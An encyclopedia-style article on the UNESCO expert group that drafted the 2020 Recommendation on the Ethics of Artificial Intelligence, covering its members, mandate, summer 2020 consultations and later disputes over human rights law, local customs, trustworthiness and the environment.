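# The UNESCO expert group that drafted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2020

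## The 24 experts and the text they wrote by May 2020

The Ad Hoc Expert Group on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AHEG) was a panel of 24 specialists who drafted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2020 for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, appointed them in March 2020. They worked entirely online because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They finished a first version in May, took in comments over the summer and completed a revised draft on 7 September. Governments then negotiated the text, and UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its Member States, adopted it on 24 November 2021, according to UNESCO's web page *Ethics of artificial intelligence*.

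### The mandate

At UNESCO, "recommendation" is a legal term for a text in which the General Conference sets out norms for regulating an issue internationally and asks governments to apply them at home, through legislation or any other means their constitutions allow. States do not ratify a recommendation, and it does not bind them. UNESCO asks them to report, generally every four years, on what they have done about it, and uses the reports to identify gaps and good practice. These rules appear in UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), the background paper of 10 April 2020 that the experts used as their working document.

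Outsiders sometimes missed the distinction. The robotics society IEEE RAS, in *Edson Prestes joins Unesco's Ethics of Artificial Intelligence group*, told its members that Prestes would help prepare "an international law".

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, made a similar slip in a more serious argument. They modelled ethical guidelines as a game in which everybody gains if enough players comply, but each player saves something by not complying. Each player starts with an endowment *b* and keeps it if enough of the group comply. If too few do, each can expect to keep only *b*(1 − *rm*), where *r* is the perceived risk that the failure does harm and *m* is the share lost. Those who comply give up a further *cb* in either case. In the simulations, compliance was highest when groups were small, the share *c* given up by complying was low and the perceived danger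 *rm* was high, which is discouraging for a worldwide agreement. LaCroix and Mohseni saw little reason to expect more from UNESCO's text than from the 84 sets of AI principles already in circulation.

The General Conference adopts a recommendation for every state in a single decision. In applying the model to UNESCO, they were therefore wrong to treat ratification as the moment when a state chooses to comply. The hard choice comes later, when a government decides whether to change its laws. Their objection still stands, and is perhaps a little stronger, because agreeing to the text is so easy for a state.

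UNESCO took up AI ethics through COMEST, its World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, an advisory body of independent experts that dates from 1998. COMEST had reported on robots in 2017, and in February 2019 it produced a *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The study identified the issues closest to UNESCO's fields (culture, education, science, communication) and added peace, sustainability, gender equality and the particular challenges for Africa. It also drew twelve general principles from existing conventions and literature: human rights, inclusiveness, flourishing, autonomy, explainability, transparency, awareness and literacy, responsibility, accountability, democracy, good governance and sustainability. COMEST pointed out that no global instrument yet covered all of this.

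The General Conference used the study as the technical basis for its discussion of the question in November 2019. In resolution 40 C/37, it found it "timely and relevant" to prepare a standard-setting instrument on AI ethics in the form of a recommendation. It asked the Director-General to submit a draft at its next session, in 2021, and to hold enough rounds of intergovernmental consultation before then, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021).

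Azoulay set up the expert group to do the first part of that job. The experts were to finish a first draft by the end of April 2020, ready for staff to translate and send out for consultations from May to July. They were then to revise it at a five-day meeting around the end of August and report to the Director-General by the middle of September. UNESCO let the group decide the draft's content and structure, but representatives of the Member States would negotiate and agree the final wording in 2021. Governments that wanted something different would have to amend the experts' text.

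### Members, bureau and UNESCO staff

In an announcement reproduced by Media Rights Agenda, UNESCO described the 24 as women and men from all geographical regions who were leading experts on the social, economic and cultural challenges of AI. Their appointments ran for 24 months, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. Japan's communications ministry (総務省) dates the group's creation to February 2020 in *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告案の現状* (2021), a month earlier than UNESCO does. Both dates could be right if UNESCO decided to form the group before it chose the members.

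LaCroix and Mohseni counted 25 researchers "from as many different countries", which is probably a miscount. UNESCO gives the number as 24 in its announcement, on its web page and in the rapporteur's report, and it mentions balance among regions but does not promise one expert per country. Another UNESCO ad hoc group of 24, including Nita Farahany and Marcello Ienca, was due to meet in Paris in April 2024 to start a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, according to Yonah's *The First Meeting of the Unesco Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2024).

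The members elected a bureau of six, four of them women. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem of South Africa became chairperson and Sang Wook Yi became rapporteur. The vice-chairs were Constanza Gomez Mont, Irena Nesterova, Golestan (Sally) Radwan and Peter-Paul Verbeek. UNESCO lists Ruttkamp-Bloem as the only chairperson, though some people call her a co-chair.

The other members included Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he directs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a computer scientist at King Saud University with a doctorate in AI and law, has advised the Saudi government on its AI strategy. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* gives both biographies. Zeng and Al-Abdulkarim later served on that body with Ruttkamp-Bloem and a fourth member of the UNESCO group, Amandeep Singh Gill. Gill had been India's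 ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament and had then run the secretariat of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. When UNESCO appointed him, he directed a Geneva-based project on digital health and AI, according to India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel*. Edson Prestes came from the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil, and Osamu Sudo was an emeritus professor of the University of Tokyo. Robert Kroplewski and Julie Owono Assevini also belonged to the group.

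The experts were independent in that they did not negotiate for their governments, though at least two of them had worked in government. LaCroix and Mohseni had doubts about the resulting text but approved of the group's mix of computer science, philosophy, law and engineering. Their model depends on how large people think a risk is, and they argued that judging AI's risks accurately probably takes many disciplines.

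Ruttkamp-Bloem is a logician and philosopher of science and technology who also works on machine ethics and AI policy, according to the World Science Forum's *Professor Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem*. When she became chair of the drafting group, she was professor of philosophy at the University of Pretoria and led the AI ethics research group at South Africa's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research. She was also a member of COMEST for 2020 to 2023, according to the IAEA's *Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem*. COMEST was the commission whose study had started the process, and she later became its chairperson. Her work in Africa included the African Union's high-level panel on emerging technologies.

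In June 2020 she told Engineering News that no global instrument existed yet because the technology was disruptive, its effects on areas such as work, security and education were complex, and countries differed in their readiness for AI. She saw the bureau's main task as finding efficient ways to bring every member's expertise into the text, and she wanted the result to keep humans at the centre of their dealings with AI.

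Azoulay held the mandate from the General Conference, appointed the experts and answered to the conference for the draft. Gabriela Ramos was Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences by July 2020, when she moderated a meeting at which UN agencies approved their joint comments on the first version, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group*. It is unclear whether she already held the post in March, but Azoulay chose the experts in any case. Ramos later wrote, in the Mail & Guardian's *From code to cooperation* (2025), that she had led UNESCO's work on developing and deploying the framework, and that Ruttkamp-Bloem had led the drafting. Ramos was campaigning to become Director-General at the time, but the two claims are compatible, because running UNESCO's project is a different job from chairing the group that wrote the text.

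Dafna Feinholz's team was part of the Secretariat, UNESCO's own staff. The Secretariat had to translate and distribute the group's documents, arrange its meetings and help prepare its reports. It also had to finalise the second draft before sending it to governments.

### Six weeks online

The experts started work at the end of March 2020 and finished at the beginning of May. They received the 10 April revision of the working document after they had started. Japan's government helped pay for the document and the drafting that followed.

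UNESCO started from the observation that there were already many principles for AI. A UN roundtable had found preliminary consensus on fifteen, and COMEST had twelve of its own, which overlapped with them. But nobody had settled which principle should prevail when two conflict. For example, a developer may need a larger dataset to remove bias, but collecting it may reduce people's privacy. UNESCO's answer was to name a few "foundational values" that the principles needed in order to work. The principles would then spell out these values for narrower areas of concern, and policy actions would put the principles into practice.

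It proposed three such values. Respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms would cover privacy, free thought and protection against hidden attempts to steer behaviour. "Leaving no one behind" would cover discrimination and bias, the needs of groups such as women, people with disabilities and different age groups, and the lack of infrastructure and law in low-income countries. This second value also meant that the wealth AI creates should be spread broadly.

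Protecting the environment needed more justification as a value, because most existing guidelines gave it little attention. UNESCO argued that people can only enjoy AI's benefits on a habitable planet, that some societies do not regard humans as separate from nature, and that international commitment to the environment was rising. The main AI methods also use more and more energy because they process more and more data. UNESCO thought that including this value could be its distinctive contribution to the global debate.

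The three values probably do not solve the problem they were meant to solve. In the dataset example, removing bias falls under leaving no one behind and privacy falls under human rights, so the conflict becomes one between two values of equal rank.

In the working document, UNESCO also wanted gender equality to be a separate principle, because treating it as a kind of dataset bias leaves out women's share of jobs, training and leadership. It suggested an ethical impact assessment, a procedure for predicting what an AI system will do to everyone it might affect, and for preventing harm. It raised the possibility of company ethics officers with the power to veto projects. It advised the group that they did not have to define AI and that trying to might be counterproductive. UNESCO thought the hardest part of the job would be clarifying what principles mean and making them work in practice.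 The experts were free to rework all of this or start again.

The experts divided into working groups under six coordinators: Kroplewski, Owono Assevini, Radwan, Ruttkamp-Bloem, Verbeek and Zeng. Three of them also sat on the bureau, so nine people held the twelve coordinator and bureau posts. According to UNESCO, the experts met online from 20 to 24 April with more than 40 observers from Member States, UN bodies and other intergovernmental organisations, who gave them written comments. Governments could therefore respond to the work before the public consultation and a year before their own negotiations.

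The finished draft is dated 15 May, 15 days after the original deadline. On 27 April, UNESCO (2020) was still announcing that the group had started work on it.

### The structure of the May text

The May text, published as UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), has a preamble and 111 numbered paragraphs. UNESCO had asked for a short text if possible, and the blank outline in the working document had 45 paragraphs, with room for three values, ten principles and five policy actions. The experts wrote six values, twelve principles and eleven policy actions.

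The experts followed the advice on definitions and left a single definition of AI out of the May text, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology. For working purposes, they described AI systems as technological systems that can process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically with some learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. They addressed the text to states and also offered it as guidance to "AI actors", meaning anyone who researches, designs, develops, deploys or uses AI.

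The experts kept all three of UNESCO's proposed values and added human dignity, living in harmony and trustworthiness. They defined human dignity as the intrinsic worth of each human being and treated it as the foundation of all rights. Living in harmony is the idea that all humans are interconnected and that AI should not turn them against each other. Trustworthiness means that people should have good reason to trust the technology.

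The twelve principles come in two groups. Eight concern the way humans and AI systems interact:

- human flourishing
- proportionality
- human oversight and determination
- sustainability
- diversity and inclusiveness
- privacy
- awareness and literacy
- multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance

The remaining four concern properties of the systems themselves: fairness, transparency and explainability, safety and security, and responsibility and accountability. This grouping is not entirely convincing, because the experts assigned the duties under fairness and responsibility to AI actors, who are people and organisations. The main additions to COMEST's 2019 list are proportionality, privacy, fairness, and safety and security. The experts also made human rights a value and dropped democracy as a heading.

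More than half of the text, 59 paragraphs, consists of policy actions, which the experts arranged under five action goals.

| Action goal | Policy actions |
|---|---|
| I. Ethical stewardship | 1. Diversity and inclusiveness |
| II. Impact assessment | 2. Labour market changes; 3. Social and economic impact; 4. Culture and the environment |
| III. Capacity building for AI ethics | 5. Education and awareness; 6. Research |
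| IV. Development and international cooperation | 7. Ethical use of AI in development; 8. International cooperation on AI ethics |
| V. Governance for AI ethics | 9. Governance mechanisms; 10. Trustworthiness of AI systems; 11. Responsibility, accountability and privacy |

The text's treatment of bias shows how its values, principles and policy actions connect. Under the value of leaving no one behind, the experts wanted discrimination and bias addressed throughout an AI system's life. The principle of diversity and inclusiveness makes this a norm for designing and using AI, with international human rights law as the minimum. Under policy action 1, states should require AI actors to disclose and combat cultural stereotyping in their systems, give users a way to report it, and work on the lack of diversity in training data and among developers.

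The experts did not resolve the conflict between principles that had worried UNESCO in April. They acknowledged trade-offs, for instance between transparency and security, but did not rank the values and principles, which the final provisions call complementary and interrelated.

The experts weakened or dropped some of UNESCO's other suggestions. They did not make gender equality a principle, although they included measures for women and girls under several policy actions. They kept the ethics officer but removed the veto, and under their text states should only encourage companies to consider creating such a post.

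The text also shows signs of haste, and probably of several groups writing at once. One heading reads "For human and flourishing". The procedure for assessing the impact of AI systems is under policy action 11, in the part on governance, although action goal II is titled "impact assessment". A scheme for states to exchange experience of their AI ethics policies appears both among the policy actions and under monitoring.

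LaCroix and Mohseni concluded from their model that bundling many proposals lowers the chance that anyone adheres to all of them, and they urged UNESCO to start with a few modest ones. The experts had instead combined many proposals in one draft. UNESCO noted on the cover that the text was not presented as exhaustive and did not necessarily represent the views of Member States, and that the group would keep revising it until early September in light of the summer's consultations.

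## The consultations of summer 2020 and the September meeting

UNESCO gathered comments on the May text through a survey, workshops run by two Montreal organisations, and regional meetings, all online. UN agencies also sent joint comments.

### The online survey

UNESCO (2020) launched the survey on 15 July and invited the general public, decision-makers, companies, scientists, the media, civil society and intergovernmental organisations to comment on the draft before 31 July. Respondents could answer in English or French, according to ActuIA (2020). UNESCO (2020) also issued the May text in Spanish.

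The short window was less of a problem for people already following the process. UNESCO had published the text on 15 May, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco launches global consultation on AI ethics* (2020), which gave them eleven weeks to prepare. Having existing material to draw on also helped. FBK-ISR, a research centre that works on religion and innovation, used its earlier response to the European Commission's white paper on AI. Individual UN agencies also used the survey platform to submit detailed comments that they had left out of their joint response.

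### The regional meetings

UNESCO organised regional and subregional meetings with host countries and institutions in all its regions. Slovenia's education ministry and its national commission for UNESCO hosted one on 27–29 July with IRCAI, an AI research centre in Ljubljana under UNESCO's auspices. It covered 23 states, including Albania, Russia and Ukraine. According to the programme in IRCAI's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, five of the experts (Ruttkamp-Bloem, Nesterova, Kroplewski, Luka Omladič and Maxim Fedorov) would present the text on the first day. Three working groups would discuss it on the second day and report on the third. At least some of the drafters could therefore hear objections in person, weeks before they saw the written comments. The organisers wanted a Recommendation that reflected different cultural values, addressed regional concerns and made AI support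 the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

Egypt's communications ministry hosted the Arab meeting on 10 and 11 August, with more than 30 experts, according to India Education Diary's *The draft text of the UNESCO Recommendation*. Ghaith Fariz, who directed UNESCO's science bureau for the Arab states, told them that the region particularly needed an ethical framework because there was a technological gap between some Arab countries and the rest of the world. He wanted the framework to steer AI towards human development, and thought the Recommendation would complement a charter on the ethics of science that the Arab League had already adopted.

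Three UNESCO offices in the region had also held sessions for Arabs aged 15 to 24 on 7–9 July, in Arabic, English and French. More than 60 young people took part.

### The Montreal workshops

Algora Lab, an ethics laboratory at the Université de Montréal, and Mila, Quebec's AI institute, ran the workshops as the "Open Dialogue on AI Ethics". They planned about 60 workshops in 25 countries, in five languages, with more than 500 citizens (Mila, *Global consultation on AI ethics*, 2020). The Quebec government contributed $65,000. The sessions took place from 15 July to 10 August (Algora Lab, *ODAI UNESCO*, 2020).

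The organisers wanted deliberation, where people, unlike respondents to an opinion survey, give each other reasons, may change their minds and try to reach a common position. According to *Le dialogue inclusif sur l’éthique de l’IA* (Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues, 2021), the organisers found local facilitators through academic, professional, diplomatic and personal networks, and trained each one individually. The facilitators helped to recruit participants, led the discussion in a language the group shared and wrote up the results.

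A standard workshop had 8 to 10 people and one theme, such as education, the environment or access to data. It lasted two and three-quarter hours, including two ten-minute breaks. The facilitators' guide, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, set out five steps:

1. **Introduction (15 minutes).** The facilitator explains the project and the participants introduce themselves.
2. **Ethical issues (30 minutes).** The facilitator reads out a short story about a future use of AI. Participants note the values, principles and issues it raises, pool them on an online board and pick three priorities, which are typically conflicts such as privacy against security. The facilitator then reads out the related recommendations from UNESCO's text.
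3. **Rating (30 minutes).** Each participant judges whether the recommendations are relevant to the story, sufficient to deal with it and applicable in practice. The group then discusses these judgements and settles on a common rating for each criterion.
4. **Rewriting (60 minutes).** The group criticises the recommendations, and can amend them, add to them or reword them completely.
5. **Conclusion (10 minutes).** The facilitator summarises the issues and ratings.

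Starting from a story lets people with no background in AI policy judge a clause by whether it would help in a concrete case. But it also gives the organisers some influence over the result, because their choice of story affects which faults people notice. Algora Lab acknowledged that its deliberation guide was "culturally tinted" and planned to adapt it to different places.

Most workshops reached an agreement, and the organisers encouraged facilitators to report any positions that remained irreconcilable. Noiseau and colleagues highlighted five points from the discussions:

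- The Recommendation should pay more attention to systemic inequalities of power between countries.
- It should give more weight to local context when states apply it.
- Preventing algorithmic discrimination requires an intersectional approach, which looks at how disadvantages such as those of race and gender combine.
- It needed more recommendations on information and communication.
- People who put AI systems to use should consider their effects on emotions and relationships.

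The request about information and communication revealed a gap in the May text. None of its eleven policy actions was devoted to the subject, although it is one of UNESCO's own fields.

The 37 standard workshops had 287 participants. Another 324 people, just over half of the total, joined 11 larger sessions instead of going through the full procedure. These sessions lasted about two hours and were a cross between a deliberation and a webinar. Noiseau and colleagues conceded that the shorter format left less time for argument and did not fully serve the aim of reaching a common decision.

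### Counting the participants

UNESCO counted more than 800 survey responses, more than 500 participants in the regional meetings, about 500 in the workshops and more than 50,000 comments on the text, according to the cover page of its September draft, *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

The organisers give a higher figure for the workshops than UNESCO does. They count 611 people from 54 countries, with the 611 being the sum of the 287 and the 324. Leaving out the shorter sessions would give 287, not UNESCO's figure. UNESCO was most likely still using a rough number close to the original plan of "more than 500". The organisers held fewer sessions than planned but reached more people, in more than twice as many countries.

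Mila's announcement in July also said that UNESCO was aiming to consult more than 50,000 *people*. Even with the higher workshop figure, the three channels together reached roughly 1,900, or about 4% of that target. Either UNESCO fell far short or the announcement misstated the target. The figure of 50,000 comments is much easier to believe. If nearly all of them came through the survey, each response averaged about 60 comments, which is plausible for a text of 111 paragraphs if UNESCO counted each remark on each paragraph separately.

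### What the UN agencies and Global Partners Digital asked for

The UN agencies commented on the draft through the High-level Committee on Programmes, which coordinates policy across the UN system. Twelve UN bodies, including the human rights office, UNICEF and the International Labour Organization (ILO), prepared the joint comments. UNESCO led this drafting group, so it helped write comments on a text its own experts had produced. Guy Ryder, the head of the ILO, chaired the committee's meeting on 29 July, and Ramos moderated it. Representatives of 37 UN entities attended, according to India Education Diary's *UN System wide consultation on Ethics of AI*. The committee broadly supported the comments but asked UNESCO to revise them, and the final version is dated 26 August.

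UNESCO's role does not seem to have softened the criticism much. The UN Chief Executives Board called the May text "a solid foundation" but listed many structural faults. It found the scope too broad and the objectives vague, which would make it hard to monitor what states did. It wanted fewer, non-overlapping values and could not see why the experts had classed fairness as a property of the technology. It also found the policy actions too long and complex, since each contained several actions. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who ran the algorithm-auditing company Eticas, viewed the policy actions more favourably. She told Computer Weekly that companies already using AI would find sensible steps they could take, including audits.

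The agencies returned to the working document's example of larger datasets conflicting with privacy and asked the experts to make clear what to do when principles conflict. They suggested using human rights law as a guide and "social dialogue" to agree on criteria. Human rights law alone would not settle the dataset example, because it sets one right against another. The agencies also warned that ranking principles could make things worse for vulnerable groups such as migrants and children.

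The agencies had many additions in mind as well. Among other things, they wanted:

- measures for the Global South, such as fair sourcing of training data, a fair share of the benefits and a leading role in governing AI
- explicit attention to the rights of children, who have no memory of a society before AI
- monitoring of AI systems throughout their use, since even an accurate algorithm can discriminate in the wrong setting
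- a more prominent ethical impact assessment, linked to existing methods for assessing effects on human rights
- explicit duties of due diligence for states and companies
- a bolder call for a stronger international legal framework

The experts probably could not have done all this and also produced the simpler, shorter text the agencies asked for.

Several committee members also wanted the text to define or explain terms such as "ethics" and "artificial intelligence", because ambiguity could make it harder to apply. Ramos replied that the UN system might not have accepted definitions of these terms, and that trying to define them could distract from the Recommendation's purpose, according to the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020). The final comments asked for clearer concepts but accepted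 Ramos's point about these two terms.

Global Partners Digital, an organisation that works on human rights in digital policy, had a narrower aim. GPD (2020) wanted the experts to add respect for human rights as a principle and to remove "fairness", "moral values" and "quality of life", which it considered subjective terms with no clear international definition. The UN agencies wanted to keep fairness and extend it to economic, racial and gender inequality. GPD's objection has some merit for a text that officials in nearly 200 countries are supposed to apply. But human rights law does not settle every question about AI, and a text on ethics that avoided every contested moral term would add little to that law.

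GPD also proposed that people be able to challenge decisions made by AI systems, and that companies offer remedies in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It said applicants for state research money should explain how their projects respect human rights, and states should enforce data protection law that meets international standards.

### From the comments to the September draft

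The experts began reviewing the comments in mid-August and met online from 31 August to 4 September to revise the text. According to UNESCO, more than 100 observers registered from 43 Member States, UN and other intergovernmental bodies, and non-governmental organisations. That was more than twice the number at the April discussions. The group finished the new draft on 7 September.

The group could have read all 50,000 comments between mid-August and the end of the month, but only by dividing them up. UNESCO's *Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020) scheduled the sessions from 10:00 to 18:00, or 40 hours over the five days. At one minute per comment, a single reader would need more than 830 hours. Split among 24 people, that is about 2,100 comments and 35 hours each, which is feasible but demanding for people with other jobs. Each member must therefore have depended on summaries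 for most of the comments, whether from colleagues, UNESCO's staff or outside partners.

Many comments were probably repetitive, so summarising them would lose little, but a summary could easily have left out an unusual objection from a single respondent. Some of the most carefully prepared material also arrived late. The UN agencies' final comments are dated five days before the meeting, and the Montreal organisers' report was due at the end of August.

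### How inclusive the process was

UNESCO's case rested mainly on the breadth of its consultation. According to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence urges human-centred governance of AI*, UNESCO said it had involved experts from 155 countries, the public, UN agencies, companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and institutions such as Stanford University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Azoulay said UNESCO had made the process "as inclusive as possible" because the stakes were universal. This claim is reasonable by the standards of the field. Noiseau and colleagues noted that the people who write AI principles have rarely consulted citizens, with a few exceptions such as the Montréal Declaration of 2018.

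The claim is weaker as a description of who took part within each country. Participants needed an internet connection and a device. The Montreal organisers tried hard to find a varied group and achieved near-parity between women and men. In their survey of participants, 41% identified with a marginalised group. But 73% of participants had a university degree, 65% of those who answered the survey were aged 18 to 34, and the organisers reached nobody between 65 and 74. The online survey probably did no better, since the workshops drew such an educated public despite this effort.

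Noiseau and colleagues replied that they did not need a representative sample because they were looking for arguments on which people converged. They found common positions across cultures, but agreement was clearest among participants with similar education, social class and knowledge of AI. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from consulting similar people.

Indigenous participants from several countries made a more basic criticism in their own session near the end of the process. They described UNESCO's consultation, and to some extent the workshops, as tokenism, and some believed that UNESCO had fixed the agenda and the results in advance. They asked UNESCO to involve Indigenous peoples properly and earlier. Noiseau and colleagues accepted much of this. The workshops had to start from a document written without Indigenous advice, and as far as they knew, UNESCO had held no consultation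 specifically with Indigenous peoples before it set up the expert group.

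## Disputes over values, human rights and culture

In September the experts simplified their May text, cutting the values from six to four and the principles from twelve to ten, and replacing eleven policy actions with ten policy areas. They also stopped dividing the principles into two groups, a division that had classed fairness as a property of machines. The September draft was still longer, at 141 paragraphs, 30 more than the May text.

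| May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted text, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity; human rights and fundamental freedoms | One value: human dignity, human rights and fundamental freedoms | Same value, with dignity named last |
| Leaving no one behind | Ensuring diversity and inclusiveness | Unchanged |
| Living in harmony | Living in harmony and peace | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
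| Protection of the environment | Environment and ecosystem flourishing | Unchanged |
| Trustworthiness | No longer a value | Unchanged |

Forty-eight Member States sent written comments on the September draft, and the Secretariat worked them into the text in January and February 2021. Technical and legal specialists from 102 states then negotiated it online in April and June, with 12 days of informal consultations between the two sessions.

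The meeting's rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, recorded the governments' main objections in UNESCO's report and often named the states that raised them. The experts' own disagreements are harder to trace. Some members and UNESCO staff have publicly explained a few of the group's choices, but the only evidence for the rest is the changed wording, which shows what the group decided but not who argued for it.

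### Ethics and human rights law

In the working document, UNESCO had told the experts to ground the text firmly in international human rights law, but they did so only in part. In the May text they required AI systems to comply with that law (paragraph 11), but they also wrote that values and principles are "not necessarily legal norms" and can shape the law (paragraph 7). In one clause of the preamble they went further and supported applying existing international law "if this application is in line with ethical frameworks" and does no harm locally. Read literally, this clause makes the application of international law conditional on ethics.

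The experts removed that condition in the September draft. They also wrote that governments, companies and others "must" respect human rights instruments (paragraph 16), and that any new law promoting the text's values must comply with international law (paragraph 9). Yet in paragraph 1 they now refused to equate ethics with law or human rights, and called ethics a "dynamic basis" for judging AI. They also kept the preamble's statement that ethics should guide states where legal norms were unclear or missing. This looks like a compromise between members who wanted a legal foundation and members who wanted ethics to stand on its own, but the only evidence for it is the wording.

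In the Rathenau Instituut's *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, Ruttkamp-Bloem said that starting from values allowed the group to include perspectives from all over the world, with nuances that would have been missing if the dominant Northern view had prevailed.

Global Partners Digital (GPD) made the opposing case in *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), published between the two sessions. GPD argued that human rights law already covers most of the harm AI does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and that no ethical framework is likely to match its standing among states. In GPD's view, offering an ethical alternative implies that the law is inadequate. GPD wrote that some people look to ethics in good faith, but others see a chance to escape their legal obligations.

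GPD was right about the preamble, since a government that dislikes a right can always say that the law is unclear. Its suggestion that the law covers nearly everything was less convincing. The experts also wanted to address damage to ecosystems and AI's effects on how people understand themselves, and human rights law covers both less fully.

Some governments shared the worry of Global Partners Digital (GPD). According to UNESCO, Ruttkamp-Bloem told the meeting that the experts did not intend to replace law and that ethical reflection could help people understand the issues. The governments still insisted on a clear hierarchy with human rights law at the top. The adopted text, UNESCO (2021), omits the refusal to equate ethics with law and the passage about unclear or missing norms. GPD concluded in August 2021 that ethics now mostly supplemented human rights rather than replacing them, though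 it still objected to undefined terms such as "quality of life".

The governments also improved how the text handles conflicts between principles. The experts had written in September that trade-offs were inevitable and that people should settle them case by case, guided by human rights law and dialogue, but "without compromising other principles or values". That is hardly possible, because a trade-off compromises something. The governments instead required any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. A developer who wants more personal data to remove bias would therefore have to show that collecting it is lawful and that a less intrusive method would not work. This requirement does not establish how much privacy a given reduction in bias is worth, but it does make clear what the developer must justify.

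### Universal rights and local customs

In both drafts the experts asked states to ensure that AI actors respect "local customs and religious traditions". The May draft made respect for customs the main duty, on the condition that it was consistent with human rights (paragraph 46). In September, the experts asked states to ensure consistency with human rights law first, "while demonstrating awareness and respect" for customs (paragraph 65). The practical difference is small, because human rights were a limit in both versions, but the new order fits what GPD and the UN agencies had asked for over the summer.

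Neither draft contained the phrase "precedence of human rights". It was added to the paragraph after the experts had finished, and Iran and Russia tried to delete it in June 2021. Russia also wanted to delete the reference to customs and religious traditions. According to UNESCO, the other states thought the paragraph struck a delicate balance and kept both phrases. The governments' text was therefore more explicit than the experts' drafts about what should happen when a custom conflicts with a right.

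Ruttkamp-Bloem has argued that many apparent conflicts of this kind are different versions of a shared value. Her example in the IEAI's *Reflections on AI* (2024) is privacy, which people in a collectivist tradition interpret differently from people in an individualist one but take just as seriously. The experts partly allowed for such differences in September by asking for privacy to be protected "both at the personal and collective level", wording they had not used in May. The governments deleted this phrase, probably because several states wanted to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the UK and Singapore would have preferred the Declaration's wording on privacy, which protects individuals from arbitrary interference.

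Radwan, the vice-chair who advised Egypt's government, was less confident that countries could agree. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020), she asked whose ethical standards a global text should use. For example, she said some countries consider a safety net for workers at risk from AI highly important, while more capitalist ones would say that it stifles innovation. She also thought that a text generic enough for everyone to accept could not be specific enough to apply, and that drafters tend to water down the language until it has little practical use.

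As a partial remedy, Radwan suggested settling differences within regions first, so that negotiators would have to reconcile about six positions instead of 193. The African Union's working group on AI had discussed a possible African position, and she said its members used the results in the UNESCO discussions. Through them, African governments' views could also reach the experts' text informally.

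The Rathenau Instituut's interview with Radwan is titled *Worldwide harmonisation AI can harm regional values*. In 2021, some governments had a similar concern about the experts' hope that shared ethical standards would help with "harmonizing" AI law across the globe. They argued that nobody had a mandate to harmonise it and that a variety of laws might allow for improvement. The final text refers to "developing" norms instead, which Russia still considered premature.

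### Trustworthiness and the environment

In the May text, the experts made trustworthiness a value and said that AI should "inspire" trust. This wording was weak because a manipulative system can inspire trust without deserving it. In September they dropped that wording and called trustworthiness an outcome of putting the principles into practice. They kept the requirement that people should have good reason to trust AI, and added that governments, companies, independent civil society and others should monitor AI systems throughout their life cycle.

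Dafna Feinholz of UNESCO's Secretariat confirmed that the change was deliberate. She told the Internet Governance Forum that many other documents treat trustworthiness as a principle, whereas all the policy actions in the Recommendation were meant to promote it. She did not say who had proposed this. The UN agencies' request for fewer, non-overlapping values is a likely cause. If a system is safe, fair, transparent and accountable, its developer can do little more to make it trustworthy, so a separate value of trustworthiness mostly repeats the others.

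The change also fits UNESCO's suggestion in the working document that the experts stop asking whether computers can do a task and ask what ethical, social and political conditions would have to hold for people to accept a computer doing it. On this view, trustworthiness depends on both the system and the institutions around it. The governments agreed that trustworthiness was an outcome but weakened the monitoring by replacing the named monitors with "relevant stakeholders as appropriate". A state can now leave out independent civil society and still claim to follow the text.

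The environment remained a value because the other values and principles do not cover it in the same way. A system can treat its users fairly and explain its decisions but still consume a lot of energy. Feinholz said this status was deliberate and gave much the same reasons as the working document.

In September the experts strengthened the draft's environmental value. They extended it from protecting the environment to the flourishing of ecosystems, and from humanity to "other living beings". They also changed "should" to "must" in the requirement that AI actors follow environmental law. They gave the environment its own policy area, in which they asked states to assess the effects of mining raw materials for AI hardware and to make developers favour methods that need less data and energy. They became more cautious about using AI to protect the planet. In May they had said that it should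 help to do so, but in September they encouraged such uses "when needed and appropriate".

There is still some overlap, since the experts kept sustainability as a separate principle. The governments left the environmental value almost unchanged.

### Living in harmony

Feinholz said the value of living in harmony brings "typically African and Asian approaches to the table" and balances the prevailing agenda. The experts based it on the idea that everyone belongs to a greater whole, which suffers when any person is "diminished". In September they added peace to the value's name, extended the connection to all living creatures and called for an "uncalculated bond of solidarity" between people.

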